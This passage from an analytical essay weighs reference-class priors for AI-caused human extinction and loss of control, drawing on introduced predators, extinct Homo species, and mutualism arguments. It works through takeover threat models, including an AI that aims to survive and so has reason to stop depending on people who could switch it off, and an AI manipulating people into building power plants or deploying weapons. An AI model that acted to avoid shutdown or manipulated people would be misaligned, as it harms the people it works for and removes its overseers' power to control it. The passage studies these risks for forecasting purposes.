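A different problem with the rate for introduced predators is that it applies to each predator species separately. If the effects simply accumulated, ten predator species would give a bird species a 5.7% chance of extinction, compared with 0.58% for one. A forecaster who uses this rate has to decide whether to count AI as one arrival or many.

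A commenter on *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* suggested that the other human species alive when *Homo sapiens* arrived were a closer match, since they needed much the same resources as *Homo sapiens*, as people and AI might. Freitas-Groff replied that perhaps one of about 18 species in the genus *Homo* (5.6%), the Neanderthals, had died out because of *Homo sapiens*. He thought the figure too uncertain to include, but it resembled his other results, so he gave the species class more weight.

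Freitas-Groff's count of 18 species probably makes the rate too low, because some of them died out before *Homo sapiens* could have met them. If only four ever met it, one extinction would make the rate 25%. But chance or interbreeding may explain the disappearance of the Neanderthals, so the rate could be zero. Freitas-Groff did not count absorption by interbreeding as extinction.

### Two classes and one weight

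Instead of dividing by apes, a forecaster can state directly how likely she thinks it is that AI belongs with humans. Let *q* be that probability, and suppose the only alternative is that AI belongs with introduced predators. Her estimate of the chance of extinction is then

*P* = *q* × 50% + (1 − *q*) × 0.6%

| Weight on "like humans" (*q*) | Weight on "like an introduced predator" | Estimate (*P*) |
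|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 5.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 45% |

These estimates are illustrations, not forecasts, because they treat a share of species as a probability for humanity, which is doubtful. But they show that the result depends mainly on whether AI is classed with humans. Doubling the predator rate to 1.2% would raise the middle estimate by only 0.3 percentage points, whereas raising *q* from 0.5 to 0.6 would raise it by about 5 points. For an estimate below 1%, she would have to be more than 99% sure that AI does not belong with humans.

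Better data on island birds would therefore hardly help her. Evidence about whether AI systems can plan, share what they learn and handle unfamiliar tasks would help much more, because it bears on *q*.

She may also want to add domesticated animals as a third class. They have never come close to wiping out the people who breed them, so she might give them a rate of zero. If she also gave them half the weight and split the rest equally between humans and introduced predators, her estimate would fall from 25% to about 13%. The extinction records don't show how much weight each class should get.

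Freitas-Groff recommends adjusting a prior by multiplying its odds. Suppose people's control over how they build AI cuts the odds of extinction to a tenth. An estimate of 45% would become 7.6%, and one of 5.5% would become about 0.6%. Two forecasters who agree on this adjustment could still reach estimates that differ by a factor of 13 because they classified AI differently at the start.

### Control of resources

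Estimates of the share that humans control vary even more than the results for extinction, from almost nothing to everything, depending on the measure. People use about half the world's land, or about 15% of the Earth's surface. Humans and their domesticated species make up 4% of animal biomass, but only 0.016% of all biomass. If land use kept growing at past rates, people would eventually use all the land.

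Freitas-Groff applied the same divisions by apes and primates to these shares. Over fifty years, the arithmetic mean for species was 6% and the geometric mean was 0.014%, more than 400 times lower. He also treated governments and corporations as a kind of superhuman intelligence, because they combine many minds, and their average share was 20%. With every class included, his prior for the share of human resources that AI would control ranged from 5% to 60%, well above his prior for extinction.

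A high share need not mean that people have lost control. An autopilot flies an airliner for most of the journey, but the airline chooses the destination. Freitas-Groff similarly told a commenter that AI could be extremely important while people stay autonomous, if people decide what AI systems do with resources. His rough guess was that AI would erode human autonomy over about 10% of the future. That estimate is more relevant to the gorilla problem than the prior for extinction, but it is based on even less data.

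### An arrival that people maintain

AI differs from both early humans and introduced predators in that the people it might displace design it, as Carlsmith pointed out, and also train it and keep it running. A forecaster who uses either as a reference class has to decide how much this difference matters.

Richards and colleagues think the comparison matters a great deal. A superintelligent system would presumably know that it depended on people, so it would have a reason to preserve them, much as people have a reason to preserve the plants that produce their oxygen. Richards and colleagues therefore expect *mutualism*, a relationship that benefits both sides, to be much more likely than competition.

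Richards and colleagues also say this dependence could end only if people automated mining, shipping, power plants, chip factories, data-centre construction and the laying of internet cables, along with the logistics that connect them. A superintelligent system might then decide that people were unnecessary or a drain on resources. They think this is a long way off, partly because robots are improving more slowly than software, and that people could intervene at each major step.

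Suppose a forecaster starts from the 25% estimate but thinks that AI could cause extinction only after people had automated this whole chain. If she gives full automation a 40% chance within the period she cares about, her estimate falls to 10%.

However, the protection might end abruptly. If machines can run nine of the chain's ten stages, AI still depends on people for the tenth, but only until someone automates it, perhaps for an ordinary commercial reason. A mining company that automated the last stage by replacing its drivers would notice that it was paying less in wages, but not that humanity had lost its bargaining position. The stages work as checkpoints only if someone is watching the whole chain and has the authority to stop it.

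The argument for mutualism also assumes that an AI system aims to survive for the long term. A system with a goal it can finish within days does not need anyone to repair the power station next year. A system that does aim to survive has a reason to keep people alive, but it also has a reason to stop depending on them, because they can switch it off.

An AI system might not have to wait for robots either. Richards and colleagues consider the possibility that it could manipulate people into building power plants or deploying weapons for it. They answer that people should learn to recognise manipulation and develop software against it, as they have done against fraudulent emails. This is sensible, but protection then depends on people's resistance to persuasion as well as on AI's need for their work.

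An AI system's dependence on people would protect them from extinction better than from losing control. Farmers depend on their hens and keep plenty of them, but the hens have no control over the farm. An AI system that needed human workers might also need far fewer than eight billion. Mutualism could therefore lower an estimate of extinction risk considerably while leaving the gorilla problem (how people can keep control over machines more intelligent than they are) largely unsolved.

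### Are the analogies worth using?

*Analogy Bank for AI Safety* gives the form of an argument by analogy: *B* implies *C*, and *A* is sufficiently like *B* in the relevant ways, so *A* implies *C*. Its example is that governments regulate cigarettes, so they should also regulate AI, because both may do more harm than good. *A* and *B* don't have to be alike in every way, and the comparison would be pointless if they were.

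The forum post also refers readers to Matthew Barnett on how analogies mislead people who mistake them for the main support of an argument. Barnett objects to most analogies about AI risk because he thinks they suggest a specific, credible model of AI when none exists. People also choose them selectively. Someone who compares AI to a baby chimpanzee that may attack its owner when it grows up could have chosen a golden retriever instead. The chimpanzee example shows that a well-raised animal can become dangerous, but it does not show that AI is likely to.

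Barnett accepts that analogies can help to explain an idea, but he wants arguments about risk to be based on detailed reasoning about AI itself. His objection also applies to *q*, because a forecaster who already fears AI can easily set it at 0.9, and the resulting estimate will reflect that fear.

One argument for analogies is that forecasters have to start from something when they discuss systems nobody has built yet. Someone who expects future AI to behave like today's is also making a comparison, and it may be a bad one if training methods change. An explicit analogy at least lets others see the comparison and criticize it.

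Freitas-Groff makes a similar case for reference classes. He cites research suggesting that good forecasters start from a base rate and then adjust it. Critics worry that each side will pick the class that suits it, which is known as "reference-class tennis". He replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that listing them shows which ones a person has to rely on to reach a high or low estimate. This is a good defence of the list but a weaker one of the averages. The research he cites supports starting from base rates where forecasters could later check their results, but nobody can yet check a forecast of human extinction.

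An analogy is most useful when it identifies a mechanism that people can look for in AI. For example, hunters may have wiped out large animals by improving their methods faster than the animals could adapt, so testers can check whether AI systems outpace human defenders. Introduced predators do most harm where native animals have no defence against them, so testers can also look for attacks that existing defences don't cover. The results would be informative even if the 50% and 0.6% figures were irrelevant.

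How much the comparison should change a forecaster's estimate depends on her other evidence. Suppose she estimates a 10% risk from detailed arguments about AI and gives the biological comparison a fifth of the total weight. Her estimate then becomes about 9% if *q* is 0.1, 13% if *q* is 0.5, and 17% if *q* is 0.9. If she relied on the comparison alone, her estimate would range from 5.5% to 45% over the same values of *q*. She should also check whether she reached her original 10% partly by thinking about gorillas, because she would then be counting the same evidence twice.
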